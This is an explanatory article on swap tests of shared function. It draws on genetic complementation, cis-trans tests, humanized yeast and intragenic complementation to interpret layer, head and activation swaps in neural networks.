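# Swap tests of shared function: what genetic complementation teaches about exchanging parts of neural networks

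## What does it mean for two parts to have the same function, and how can a swap test it?

In a swap test, a researcher removes or disables one part of a system, supplies another, and checks whether the system still does what it did before. Geneticists have used such tests since the mid-twentieth century, first to sort mutations into genes and later to find out whether one gene can do another's work. Researchers who study artificial neural networks run similar experiments by carrying a value from one run of a network into another, copying one layer over another, or joining the front of one network to the back of a second. In both fields, researchers hope to conclude that two parts have the same function. That phrase has at least four meanings, and in practice two parts can have the same function in one sense but not in another.

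### The parts of a genome and the parts of a network

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. An allele is one version of a gene, and geneticists call the normal version the wild type. Humans, flies and pea plants are diploid, which means their cells carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, and so two alleles of nearly every gene. A mutation is recessive if its effect appears only in an organism with no normal allele of that gene. A knockout is an organism in which researchers have disabled a gene. A paralogue is a duplicate of another gene in the same genome, made by an ancient copying event and often somewhat changed since.

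A neural network is a long calculation in stages, and each stage is a layer. Its weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way to an output, and they differ with every input. Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as

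$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have written to it. (They leave out a rescaling step.) The attention term is itself a sum with one entry per head. At any depth, then, the stream equals the encoded input plus everything that heads and MLPs have written so far, and a researcher can strike out one entry or write in a different one. The parts are still not independent. Each later layer reads the whole sum, so a change to one entry alters the entries after it.

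Copying weights resembles replacing a gene more closely than copying an activation does, because the new part then computes its own response to every input. Copying an activation supplies one result on one occasion, like injecting a dose of protein that another cell made. In both cases, the donor is the system we copy from, and the host is the system we copy into.

### Four meanings of "same function"

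Biologists disagree about the word "function" even before anyone adds "same". Keeling, Garza and colleagues (2019), in *The meanings of 'function' in biology*, had four readers classify 42 uses of the word in abstracts about newly evolved genes. All four chose the same single meaning in only five cases. Some of the trouble comes from an old dispute in philosophy over whether a part's function is the effect for which evolution selected it or simply what it contributes to the system now. Swap tests bear only on what a part contributes now. Within that narrower idea, "A and B have the same function" can still mean any of these:

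- A and B have the same input-output map: they return the same output whenever they receive the same input.
- A and B make the same contribution to the behaviour of one system, so that losing either does the same harm.
- A and B can replace each other without a change in behaviour.
- A and B work by the same internal mechanism.

Two parts can contribute equally to a result without being able to replace each other. ROTEL's *Complementation*, a chapter of an open genetics textbook, describes a plant that makes purple pigment in two chemical steps, each of which depends on a different gene. If the plant loses either gene, its flowers are white. Judged by colour alone, the two genes contribute equally, but the enzyme for one step cannot carry out the other.

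Two systems can give the same output for every input and still work very differently. A table that lists every possible input with its answer would match a calculating machine on every question but share none of its working. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) uses this case to argue against the view that matching behaviour settles what a system computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a less artificial example, a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with Fourier transforms, where a person might carry digits.

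In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, and a feed-forward chain, which does not, with identical input-output statistics at the delay where the answer appears. No number of trials that set the input and read that output can tell the two apart, but recording a single internal unit identifies the right one with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. They also trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the answer, found by copying activations between inputs, had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A perfect score therefore does not determine a network's internal arrangement, although the different counts need not mean different algorithms,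 since one algorithm can be spread over more or fewer units.

If two parts have the same map on every possible input, each can replace the other in any host that uses only their outputs. But a successful swap in one host doesn't show that the parts have the same map, because that host may never supply the inputs on which they differ.

### Same for which inputs, in which host, by which measure?

If one part doubles its input and another squares it, their outputs are equal only when the input is 0 or 2, the solutions of $2x = x^2$. A researcher who tested only those two inputs would find no difference between the parts.

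If a host only checks whether a part's output exceeds 4, the parts $2x$ and $x^2$ are interchangeable for every input from zero upward, because both outputs exceed 4 exactly when $x$ exceeds 2. This holds even though the outputs themselves almost never match. An input of −3 breaks the agreement, since one part returns −6 and the other 9. The agreement also breaks in a host that uses the number itself. The measure matters as well. A researcher who tolerates errors of up to 1 will accept the swap for every input between 0 and 2, because the outputs there never differ by more than 1. A claim that two parts are equivalent therefore needs to specify the inputs, the host and the measure.

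In physiology, too, whether two states have the same function depends on the measure. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, describe two states of the spinal cord that bend a joint by 43° and 47°. These are functionally the same if the measure is the size of the movement, but different if it is the timing of the nerve signals. True duplicates stay alike in all conditions, but different parts that produce the same output in one condition may differ in another, so observing one condition can't distinguish the two cases. Paclet and Duprat cite two circuits in the crab's stomach that behave alike at baseline and under one disturbance, but differently under another.

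Under a strict definition, two layers of a network would be interchangeable only if the swap worked on every possible input. An experiment can test only a finite number, so its result depends heavily on which inputs are chosen. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) replaced layers of the language model GPT-2 Medium with other layers from the same model and measured the change in its predictions over 100 prompts, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. For the best-matched pair, the average change was 0.036. The worst prompt produced a change of 0.25, about seven times as large, and an untested prompt could produce a larger one.

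Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measured how well one attention head can stand in for another on a single input. They delete head $i$, turn head $j$ up or down to whatever strength helps most, and compute

$$S_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in output with } j \text{ compensating}}{\text{change in output with } i \text{ simply deleted}}.$$

A score of 1 means full repair and a score near 0 means no help. The score from $i$ to $j$ generally differs from the score from $j$ to $i$, so "A can replace B" and "B can replace A" are separate claims. The score also changes with the input. With five candidates to choose from, a head's most common best substitute was best on only 31.25% of 32 inputs, hardly more than random choice would produce. This variation is systematic, since the best substitute stayed the same 83.3% of the time under a mild change of colour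 in an image, but only 16.7% of the time between different images.

### Two tests with opposite logic

The complementation test, on which Seymour Benzer based an experimental definition of the gene, combines two damaged genomes in one organism. For example, a breeder might cross two white-flowered plants that each have a recessive mutation. If one plant lacks a working gene A and the other lacks a working gene B, each passes on the working copy that the other is missing. The offspring have one working copy of each gene, and their flowers are purple. If both plants lack a working gene A, the offspring inherit two broken copies of A and their flowers stay white. Failure to restore the colour therefore suggests that the two mutations are in the same gene.

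A replacement test puts an intact but different part into a damaged system. For example, a researcher removes a gene and supplies its paralogue or the corresponding gene from another species. In this test, success suggests that the original and the replacement share a function.

| | Complementation test | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher combines | Two damaged genomes | A host without its own part, and an intact donor part |
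| Function returns | The mutations probably lie in different genes | The donor part can do the job in this host |
| Function stays lost | The mutations probably lie in the same gene | The donor part cannot do the job in this host, at least as supplied |

Complementation tests whether two faults lie in the same unit, whereas replacement tests what a working unit can do. The purple offspring are therefore not evidence that genes A and B do the same thing. The parent that lacks A is white even though it has two working copies of B, so B, in its ordinary amount and place, cannot make up for the loss of A.

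Research on Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease in which cells cannot repair one kind of DNA damage, has used both kinds of reasoning. To find out which gene was faulty, researchers fused a patient's cells with cells from a known group of patients and added a drug that causes this damage. ROTEL explains that if the fused cells died, both sets had the same broken gene. To find a gene that nobody had yet located, researchers put fragments of a healthy person's DNA into patients' cells, one fragment per cell, and added the drug again. They then looked for cells that survived, because those had received the missing gene.

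Swaps of activations, heads and layers follow the replacement pattern: researchers treat preserved or suitably redirected behaviour as the sign of a shared function.

### Necessity, sufficiency and what a successful swap leaves open

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example that oxygen is necessary for human life. Birth within earshot of the Bow Bells is by tradition both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. Experimenters use the words more loosely. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, they show that a component is necessary by inactivating it and seeing the function fail. They show that it is sufficient by putting it back, or driving it harder than usual, and seeing the function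 return or increase.

"Sufficient" in this laboratory sense always means sufficient given the rest of the system. A gene restores pigment only in a cell that has everything else pigment requires. EASE's *The phrase “necessary and sufficient”* (2018) reports that Yoshihara and Yoshihara argued in 2018 that biologists often reason wrongly when they borrow this phrase from logic, and proposed "indispensable and inducing" for most cases. Anderson and Sternberg replied in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”* (2019) that the complaint depends on too narrow a definition of the words. The traditional terms do no harm as long as writers specify the host and the conditions.

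If a researcher replaces part A with part B and the behaviour persists, either B performs A's function or the behaviour never depended on A. The researcher can distinguish these explanations only by removing A without replacing it. This is why Chen and colleagues divide by the damage from deletion and skip cases where that damage is negligible.

Activation swaps raise a further difficulty because whether a head is sufficient or necessary can depend on the network's threshold, even when the head's output stays the same. In a toy network, three heads each write 2 into the residual stream on input A and 0 on input B, and the network answers "yes" when the total reaches 2 and "no" otherwise. Copying one head's 2 from A into the run on B changes the answer from "no" to "yes", so each head is sufficient. Deleting any one head on A leaves a total of 4, which still gives a "yes", so no head is necessary.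 If the threshold is 6 instead, deleting any head on A changes the answer to "no", and copying one head's 2 into B no longer produces a "yes".

Copying an activation from one input to another tests the difference between a part's values on the two inputs, while deletion tests the part's whole value on one input. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in general, neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions. For example, a head that writes 5 on both inputs could be indispensable, but a swap would not reveal this because the copied value equals the old one.

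Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object to the common inference that if changing some components changes a behaviour, those components are *the* mechanism. The experiment shows that changing them is enough to change the output, but changing other pathways may work equally well. When they compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Researchers can also make the opposite error and overlook a part's role because it seems unnecessary. Several studies had found the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus, unnecessary for retrieving memories, and *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* warns that researchers who relied on those studies alone might have missed that the region is sufficient for retrieval. In that paper's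 account, a finding that a region is dispensable applies only under a defined set of conditions.

A part can be necessary in a network as it stands even if another part could do its job. The artificial network built for *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) has 24 components with known roles. Some form redundant pairs, in which deleting one member does little but deleting both removes the function. In other pairs, one member works and its duplicate is idle. Deleting the working member does real damage, and substituting the duplicate repairs it.

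## What does the genetic complementation test show, and when does it mislead?

A complementation test on white-flowered plants assumes that one working copy of each gene is enough to make the pigment. If it isn't, the offspring will be white even when the mutations lie in different genes. A stricter version, the cis-trans test, checks the assumption by comparing two organisms that carry the same mutations in different arrangements.

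### Lewis's two arrangements

The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of the fly geneticist Edward Lewis, credits him with inventing this test, which grew out of the doctoral research he began at Caltech in 1939. Lewis (1955), in *Some Aspects of Position Pseudoallelism*, wrote the two arrangements as $ab/{+}{+}$ and $a{+}/{+}b$. Here $a$ and $b$ are mutations at two nearby sites, a plus sign is a normal site, and the slash separates the two chromosomes of a pair. In the cis arrangement, $ab/{+}{+}$, one chromosome carries both mutations and the other is intact, while in the trans arrangement, $a{+}/{+}b$, each carries one.

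| | Both mutations in gene A | One mutation in A, one in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cis | One working A, two working B: normal | One working A, one working B: normal |
| Trans | No working A, two working B: mutant | One working A, one working B: normal |

The cis organism is the control. It has the same mutations as the trans organism and the same number of normal sites, so if the rest of the genome is the same, any difference between the two comes from how the mutations are arranged on the chromosomes. The cis organism should look normal whether or not the mutations are in the same gene, because one of its chromosomes is intact. If it looks mutant, either one of the mutations is dominant or a single intact set of genes isn't enough. In both cases, a mutant trans organism isn't evidence that the mutations share a gene.

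Lewis worked this out using two mutations that roughen and shrink a fly's eyes, Star and asteroid. Lewis (1998) recalls in *The bithorax complex* that a fly with one copy of Star has slightly small, slightly rough eyes, and a fly with two copies of asteroid has eyes about half the normal size. A fly with Star on one chromosome and asteroid on the other is nearly eyeless, so geneticists had thought asteroid was another allele of Star. To make the cis fly, Lewis needed a rare crossover, an exchange between paired chromosomes, that put both mutations on the same one. The resulting flies had nearly normal eyes, indistinguishable from those of flies with Star alone. The severe defect therefore depended on the mutations being on opposite chromosomes.

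Geneticists had long defined the gene as a stretch of chromosome within which crossing over does not occur. Star and asteroid were two genes by that definition, because Lewis had separated them by crossing over, but they behaved like one gene in the trans fly. Lewis proposed that they were neighbouring duplicates that controlled successive steps of a reaction carried out at the chromosome itself. He later acknowledged that this model did not fit what biologists had since learned about genes.

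### Benzer's cistron

In 1955, Seymour Benzer published work that based the definition on function. Harvard University's *Benzer pushes genetics to the level of nucleotides* (2025) describes the experiments, which used T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses with a mutation in the rII region grow on *E. coli* strain B, but their growth falls more than a hundred-million-fold on strain K12. Benzer could therefore grow mutants on B and use K12 to test whether rII was working.

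A virus has only one chromosome, so Benzer infected a K12 cell with two viruses at once. For the cis control, he used a virus with two rII mutations and a normal virus. Both multiplied, because the normal chromosome supplied the rII function for both. For the trans test, he used two viruses with one mutation each. Some pairs multiplied and others did not. Two mutant viruses can also exchange DNA and occasionally produce a normal one, but complementation produces far more offspring than this exchange does.

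The mutations that failed together fell into two adjacent stretches of the rII region, which Benzer named A and B. A virus with a fault in A could grow alongside one with a fault in B, but not alongside another with a fault in A. Benzer later coined the word "cistron", from cis and trans, for a stretch of the genetic map whose mutations fail to complement one another. His crosses also showed that crossing over could separate mutations no more than about a dozen DNA letters apart. It could therefore divide a cistron at many points, so crossing over between two mutations no longer meant that they lay in different genes.

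A cistron in this sense is a stretch of DNA that must be intact on at least one chromosome. Geneticists could use the test to find these stretches without knowing what they do, which made it useful before anyone could read a DNA sequence.

### Sorting mutations into genes

In a large collection of mutants, many of the mutations will be in the same genes. Geneticists usually map each mutation to a region of a chromosome, then cross it with others from the same region. *Complementation* (Yook 2005, in WormBook) gives the example of Sydney Brenner, who used mapping and complementation to sort 256 mutations in the worm *C. elegans* into 77 groups, an average of just over three mutations per gene. Testing every pair would have taken 32,640 crosses.

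Both mutations must be recessive. A dominant mutation produces its defect even beside a normal copy of the gene, so every cross involving it looks like a failure to complement, whatever the second mutation is. Semi-dominant mutations, which have a mild effect in one copy and a stronger one in two, are usable if the researcher can tell the two effects apart.

Two mutants with defects in the same gene can look different. Yook explains that the worm gene lin-3 is needed for the vulva, the male's mating spicules and fertility. One lin-3 mutation disrupts only the vulva, while another mainly affects the spicules, fertility and survival. A researcher who grouped mutants by appearance would probably assign these two to different genes.

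Sorting mutations into groups also requires that if mutation 1 fails to complement mutation 2, and 2 fails to complement 3, then 1 fails to complement 3. Hawley and Gilliland (2006), in *Sometimes the result is not the answer*, judge the test highly effective and accurate in most cases, but they describe exceptions in which mutations in the same gene complement each other or mutations in different genes fail to.

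### When one gene looks like two

Complementation between two mutations in the same gene is called intragenic complementation. It can happen in at least three ways.

The first involves a harmful product. The worm gene sqt-1 encodes a collagen, one of the proteins that build the worm's outer covering. A mutation called sc101 alters the protein, while sc103 is a null mutation, which leaves the gene with no working product. Worms with two copies of either mutation have defective tails, yet worms with one copy of each are normal. Yook infers that the altered collagen interferes with normal assembly, and that replacing one of its two copies with a null removes the harm by reducing the amount of altered collagen, not by supplying a working one.

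In the second case, one faulty subunit stabilises another. Many proteins work only when several chains fit together, and a badly folded chain can ruin the whole complex. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed in 1964 that two differently damaged chains might compensate for each other's faults, so that they work together although neither works alone. Yook suggests that the worm gene let-2, which encodes a chain of the collagen that supports the sheets between tissues, may be an example. Its mutations complement one another in a pattern that can't be sorted into groups, and the mildest, b246, complements all the others. Each collagen molecule contains only one let-2 chain, so any stabilising must happen between molecules, which join at their ends into a lattice. This explanation is still a conjecture, but it fits the position of the b246 mutation, which is in a relatively heat-stable part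 of the chain.

The third kind, the most frequently reported in *C. elegans*, occurs when a gene has separable functions and each mutation damages a different one. The gene gld-1 encodes an RNA-binding protein needed for making both eggs and sperm. A worm with two copies of a class C mutation makes sperm but no eggs, and a worm with two copies of a class D mutation makes eggs but no sperm. A worm with one copy of each mutation is normal, presumably because the class C protein still supports sperm production and the class D protein still supports egg production. Under a strict reading of the test, the two mutations would be assigned to different genes. They do affect functions that can be damaged independently, but both functions belong to one gene and one protein.

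A null allele is a useful partner for detecting this third kind because it has no remaining function to contribute. In lin-3, for example, the mutation that mainly affects the spicules complements the vulva mutation for vulva formation, but the null complements neither. Using a null does not help with the first kind, as in sqt-1, where the null is the allele that restores the normal worm.

The result of a complementation test can also depend on temperature. Stearns and Botstein (1988), in *Unlinked Noncomplementation*, studied yeast genes for tubulin, the protein that forms the microtubules that pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. At 14 °C, one of their mutations in the beta-tubulin gene complemented several other mutations in the same gene and failed to complement two others. At 11 °C, it failed to complement any of them. Judged by the test at 14 °C alone, some of these mutations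 would wrongly appear to be in different genes.

### When two genes look like one

The simplest cause of the opposite error is a single mutation that damages two genes. The worm genes cha-1 and unc-17 share a stretch of DNA at their start. Most unc-17 mutations complement cha-1 mutations, but three do not. Yook reports that one of the three deletes DNA needed to process the messenger RNA of unc-17 and probably of cha-1, while the other two map to the stretch that both genes share.

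In more puzzling cases, the organism is mutant even though each mutation damages only its own gene and each gene still has a normal copy. Geneticists call this second-site noncomplementation and have two main models of how it arises.

In the dosage model, the process needs a minimum amount of product. Losing one copy of either gene leaves enough, but losing one copy of each does not. Yeast has two genes for alpha-tubulin, TUB1 and TUB3, whose proteins are about 90% identical. Stearns and Botstein found that a cold-sensitive mutation in TUB1 fails to complement a null mutation in TUB3 at 14 °C. The null mutation produces no protein that could interfere, so they attributed the failure to too little total working alpha-tubulin.

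In the poison model, an altered product does active harm, usually by joining a complex and disrupting it. The clearest evidence comes from fruit flies. Microtubules are built from pairs of one alpha-tubulin and one beta-tubulin. *Interacting proteins identified by genetic interactions* (Hays, Deuring and colleagues, 1989) describes a mutation called nc33 that failed to complement mutations in a beta-tubulin gene active only in the testis. The mutation is in an alpha-tubulin gene, where it replaces the amino acid valine with methionine at position 177. nc33 failed to complement even a null allele of the beta-tubulin gene, but a chromosome missing the alpha-tubulin gene altogether did complement that null allele.

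If a shortage of alpha-tubulin were the cause, deleting the gene should have done at least as much harm as altering it. A simple count shows how the altered protein can do more harm than having no protein from that gene. Suppose each gene copy makes one unit of protein, alpha- and beta-tubulin always pair when both are available, and normal and altered alpha-tubulin compete equally for beta-tubulin.

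| Fly | Normal alpha | Altered alpha | Beta | Normal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully normal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One beta null | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One nc33 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One nc33 and one beta null | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| One alpha deletion and one beta null | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the fourth row, half of the scarce beta-tubulin is wasted on altered partners. If the cell can manage with half the normal number of pairs but not a quarter, only that fly will be mutant, as was observed. Stearns and Botstein used the same arithmetic for yeast with one altered alpha gene and one altered beta gene, where again only a quarter of the pairs are normal. They also considered that a faulty pair might join the end of a growing microtubule and stop it from growing further. Extra normal tubulin would fix a shortage of normal pairs but not this blockage. Hays and colleagues left open whether nc33 does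 its damage in the pair or in the finished microtubule.

Regan and Fuller, in *Interacting genes that affect microtubule function*, found a similar case in the fly gene *haywire*, where the mutations again failed to complement only when the altered product was present. Comparing a suspect mutation with a deletion of the same gene therefore distinguishes the two models. The same comparison matters in neural networks, because removing a part and corrupting it are different experiments there too.

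The cis control can also expose this error when the two genes are close enough to put both mutations on one chromosome. The proteins mix freely in the cell, so under either model the cis organism should be as defective as the trans one. If the genes are far apart or on different chromosomes, mapping shows that they are separate genes.

Researchers have also made use of this error, because genes whose mutations fail to complement each other may encode proteins that touch. In yeast, Stearns and Botstein screened about 20,000 colonies for mutations that failed to complement beta-tubulin mutations and found three, two in the beta-tubulin gene itself and one in TUB1. They then screened 15,000 colonies against the TUB1 mutation and found four, two in TUB1, one in TUB3 and one in the beta-tubulin gene. Across both screens, three mutations were in a different gene from the one tested and four were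 in the same gene, so the supposedly exceptional result was nearly as common as the expected one.

The failures were also specific. The TUB1 mutation complemented six mutations in other genes that block cell division at about the same stage. It failed to complement some beta-tubulin mutations but complemented others that were just as severe. A poor fit between two particular altered proteins could produce this pattern, but a general weakening of cell division would not. *Genetic Theory and Analysis* (Miller, Miller and Hawley, 2023) classifies cases partly by this kind of specificity. Poisonous interactions depend on the particular mutation in both genes, while sequestration, in which an altered protein ties up a normal partner, depends on the particular mutation in only one.

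Even so, a failure to complement does not prove that two proteins touch. Yook describes a mutation that alters the worm protein UNC-13, which helps nerve cells release their signals. The mutation fails to complement mutations in genes for UNC-13's known partners. It also fails to complement mutations in genes that affect the supply of material at the synapse, though their products are not known to bind UNC-13. It does complement mutations in three genes that have no direct role in the release cycle. The test therefore detected a shared process, and physical contact is one possible reason for a failure to complement. Hawley and Gilliland conclude that another kind of screen has proved far more effective at finding interacting genes. Researchers start with a mutation that already causes a partial defect when present in one copy, then look for second mutations that make the defect worse.

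### Complementation for traits measured by degree

Purple and white are easy to tell apart, but many traits vary by degree, and strains from the wild differ at thousands of sites. A quantitative complementation test asks whether two strains carry functionally different alleles of one gene. Highfill, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Naturally Segregating Variation at Ugt86Dd Contributes to Nicotine Resistance in Drosophila melanogaster*, used it on two fly strains, the nicotine-sensitive A3 and the more resistant A4. They crossed each strain to flies that lacked a small piece of chromosome and to matched control flies that had it. This gave four kinds of offspring, and for each kind they measured the fraction of larvae that survived to adulthood on food containing nicotine. Their model was

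$$y = \mu + S + D + (S \times D),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $S$ the effect of the strain, $D$ the effect of the deletion, and $S \times D$ the interaction, meaning the extent to which the deletion's effect depends on the strain.

Suppose that 60% of the A3 offspring and 70% of the A4 offspring survive in the control crosses. If the deletion lowers both figures by 20 points, the strains still differ by 10 points and there is no interaction. If it lowers A3 to 20% and A4 to 60%, the difference grows to 40 points. The deletion has removed the other parent's copy of the gene, and A3's own allele can't make up for the loss. A significant interaction like this counts as a failure to complement. Highfill and colleagues found such differences in a cluster of genes for detoxifying enzymes and traced most of the effect to 22 missing DNA letters in one of them, Ugt86Dd. When they edited a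 resistant strain to damage that gene, resistance fell sharply, which is much stronger evidence of the gene's role than the cross alone.

The interaction could also arise because the A3 and A4 offspring differ across the whole genome. Half a dose of a gene may be harmful in one genetic background and harmless in the other, which would produce an interaction even if the two strains had identical alleles of the gene under test.

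The reciprocal hemizygosity test removes this ambiguity. The researcher crosses two strains to make two versions of the same hybrid, one with the first parent's copy of the gene deleted and the other with the second parent's copy deleted. Each hybrid is hemizygous, meaning it has only one copy of the gene. The hybrids differ only in which parent's allele remains, so background and dosage cannot explain any difference in their traits.

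Kim, Huh and colleagues (2012), in *A Noncomplementation Screen for Quantitative Trait Alleles in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, showed how much this control matters. They crossed nine yeast strains to a library of strains that each lack one of nearly 4,700 genes, and measured the colour and size of the colonies. They found 595 genes that failed to complement in at least one strain. Removing those that also had an effect in control crosses left 366. Only 36 of these also had an effect when both copies were missing, and 25 of the 36 gave the same result when Kim and colleagues remade the hybrids. They could build the reciprocal pairs for 18 genes, which had 44 alleles among them, and the test eliminated 30 of those alleles.

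The library caused part of the trouble. Making a deletion can accidentally cause mutations elsewhere in the genome, and these were not always recessive. Kim and colleagues had crossed five of the strains to two versions of the library, which should have given similar results. Of the 268 genes that failed to complement in these crosses, only 19 did so with both versions. Measurement error and strict cut-offs explain some of the mismatch. But for two of the five genes they examined closely, the result depended on whether the library strain also lacked LYS2, an unrelated gene deleted as a laboratory marker.

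Not all of the 14 remaining alleles were genuine either. Two had no sequence differences from the laboratory strain in or next to the gene, so the gene could not have caused the effect. Kim and colleagues retested ten of the others after breeding the deletion strains back to their parents to remove accidental mutations. Only one, an allele of the gene DUG3, had an effect whichever way round they made the cross, and its effect on colour was the reverse of what they had first seen. But an allele of CTT1 from a smaller pilot screen passed both rounds of testing. CTT1 encodes an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, and hybrids whose only copy of CTT1 was this allele were as sensitive to hydrogen peroxide as hybrids with no CTT1 at all.

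## What does it show when one gene can replace another?

One gene can replace another even when the two come from very different species. Lee and Nurse (1987), in *Complementation used to clone a human homologue*, showed this with humans and fission yeast, a single-celled fungus. The two species have evolved separately for roughly a billion years. The yeast cells had a faulty copy of cdc2, a gene that controls cell division. Lee and Nurse gave them a library of human cDNAs (DNA copies of the messages that cells make from their genes) and selected the cells that no longer had the defect. These cells carried a human gene whose predicted protein was very similar to the yeast protein.

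Lee and Nurse had picked the human gene only because it rescued the yeast cells, so the similarity in sequence was separate evidence that they had found the true counterpart and not an unrelated gene that worked by some other route. They concluded only that parts of the mechanism that controls cell division are probably the same in yeast and humans. *Efforts to make and apply humanized yeast* (Laurent, Young and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier rescue of this kind, in which another group used human RAS genes in 1985 to rescue budding yeast, a distant relative of fission yeast, that lacked its own.

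### How the assay works

Genes in two species are orthologues if they descend from a single gene in the species' last common ancestor. Budding yeast has more than 2,000 genes with human orthologues. Most large screens use only the essential ones, without which the cell dies, because growth then gives a simple reading. A common version of the assay has four steps:

1. Take a diploid yeast strain in which a drug-resistance gene sits in place of one copy of the essential gene. The other copy keeps the cell alive.
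2. Add a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that carries the human gene and a yeast promoter to switch it on.
3. Starve the cells so that they form spores, which have one set of chromosomes each. Half the spores inherit the yeast gene, and half inherit the resistance gene in its place.
4. Grow the spores on the drug. It kills those that still have the yeast gene, and the rest form colonies only if the human gene does the missing work.

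In this test, an empty plasmid must not restore growth, but a plasmid with the yeast gene should. The yeast gene restored growth in 41 of 42 strains in *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence* (Laurent, Garge and colleagues, 2020). The rescued cells must also depend on the human gene. *Systematic Humanization of the Yeast Cytoskeleton* (Garge, Laurent and colleagues, 2020) checked this with a chemical that kills any cell still carrying the plasmid. A cell that relied on the human gene could not survive the treatment, because it could not live without the plasmid either.

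Researchers can also disable the yeast gene with heat, using strains whose version of the gene works at 25 °C but fails at about 37 °C. This is convenient, but Ólafsson, Haase and Boeke (2023) warn in *Humanization reveals pervasive incompatibility of yeast and human kinetochore components* that the faulty yeast protein may keep some activity in the heat, and that the foreign protein may merely boost that activity. They recommend deleting the whole gene instead. A third method uses CRISPR to cut the yeast gene and lets the cell repair the break with the human sequence. The human gene then sits where the yeast gene was, under the yeast gene's controls.

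### Replaceability follows the pathway

The first large screen of this kind covered 414 essential yeast genes that each have a single human orthologue. Human genes replaced 176 of them (43%), and including previously published rescues raised the share to 47%. Laurent and colleagues then tested 130 yeast genes that have several human orthologues because of later duplications. For 52 of them (40%), at least one human orthologue worked. In 34 of these 52 human gene families, some members replaced the yeast gene and others did not, and in only 12 did all of them succeed. Across both screens, human genes could replace 248 essential yeast genes (41%) and could not replace 355. A 2022 review by Kachroo, Vandeloo and colleagues, *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution*, gives a similar figure of about 40%.

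Protein pairs that share more than half of their amino acids are easier to exchange than pairs that share less than a fifth. Most pairs lie in between, where similarity predicts little. For genes with a single orthologue, the best predictor is the pathway or protein complex to which the gene belongs. Human versions could replace 17 of the 19 yeast genes tested in the pathway that makes sterols (cholesterol in humans, ergosterol in yeast). Most genes for making haem, the iron-carrying part of haemoglobin, were replaceable too. But no human gene could replace a member of the origin recognition complex, which marks where DNA copying starts, or of the MCM complex, which helps start it.

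A likely reason is that an enzyme in a metabolic pathway mainly has to make the right small molecule, whereas a member of a large complex has to fit the proteins around it. For example, human PMVK and yeast Erg8 carry out the same reaction in the sterol pathway but do not descend from a common ancestral gene, and PMVK still rescued yeast with a heat-sensitive Erg8.

In the proteasome, a barrel-shaped complex that breaks down unwanted proteins, human genes could replace the yeast genes for 21 of the 28 subunits tested. The seven failures were clustered, with two neighbours in the lid and five together in the barrel's beta ring. Every subunit tested in the adjoining alpha ring could be replaced. Kachroo and colleagues report that replacing yeast genes with ones from *E. coli* also gave results that varied by module.

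### A failed swap may come from a poor fit

One of the human beta-ring genes that failed to replace its yeast counterpart was PSMB7, which encodes the subunit β2. Researchers screened random mutants of the gene and found that a single change, from the amino acid serine to glycine at position 214, was enough to keep yeast alive. Unaltered human β2 also worked if the yeast cell had the human version of the neighbouring subunit, β3. The failure therefore came from how the protein fitted into the ring. The changed amino acid acts as an adapter, rather like the small trained map researchers use to stitch parts of two neural networks together.

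The successful swap is just as easy to misread, because it showed only that human β2 could take its place in the proteasome's structure, not whether it could cut proteins there. β2 normally cuts proteins, but a version of the mutant with its cutting site disabled still rescued the yeast. The cell can do without cutting by β2 as long as the proteasome assembles and its other cutting subunits work.

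A human gene can replace the host's own version in one species but not in another. PCNA is a ring-shaped protein that holds the DNA-copying machinery onto the strand. Human PCNA can't replace the budding yeast version, but it can replace the one in fission yeast, which copies DNA more like humans do. The human cell-division genes CDC2 and CDK2 can each replace the budding yeast gene CDC28, but only CDC2 rescued fission yeast with a faulty cdc2 under the conditions tested. Tests in budding yeast alone would have made the two human genes seem interchangeable.

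A human gene can also fail because the cell makes too much of its product or makes it at the wrong time. The haem gene UROS, for example, is toxic to yeast under a foreign promoter but works under the yeast gene's own controls. For all these reasons, Kachroo and colleagues think a real difference in function is unlikely to explain most failures in deeply conserved complexes and pathways.

### Replacing the neighbours as well

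Suppose two yeast proteins have changed their contact surfaces together over time, and their two human counterparts have done the same. Each human protein will then fail when swapped into yeast alone, but the pair may work together. This suggests replacing a whole module when its genes fail individually.

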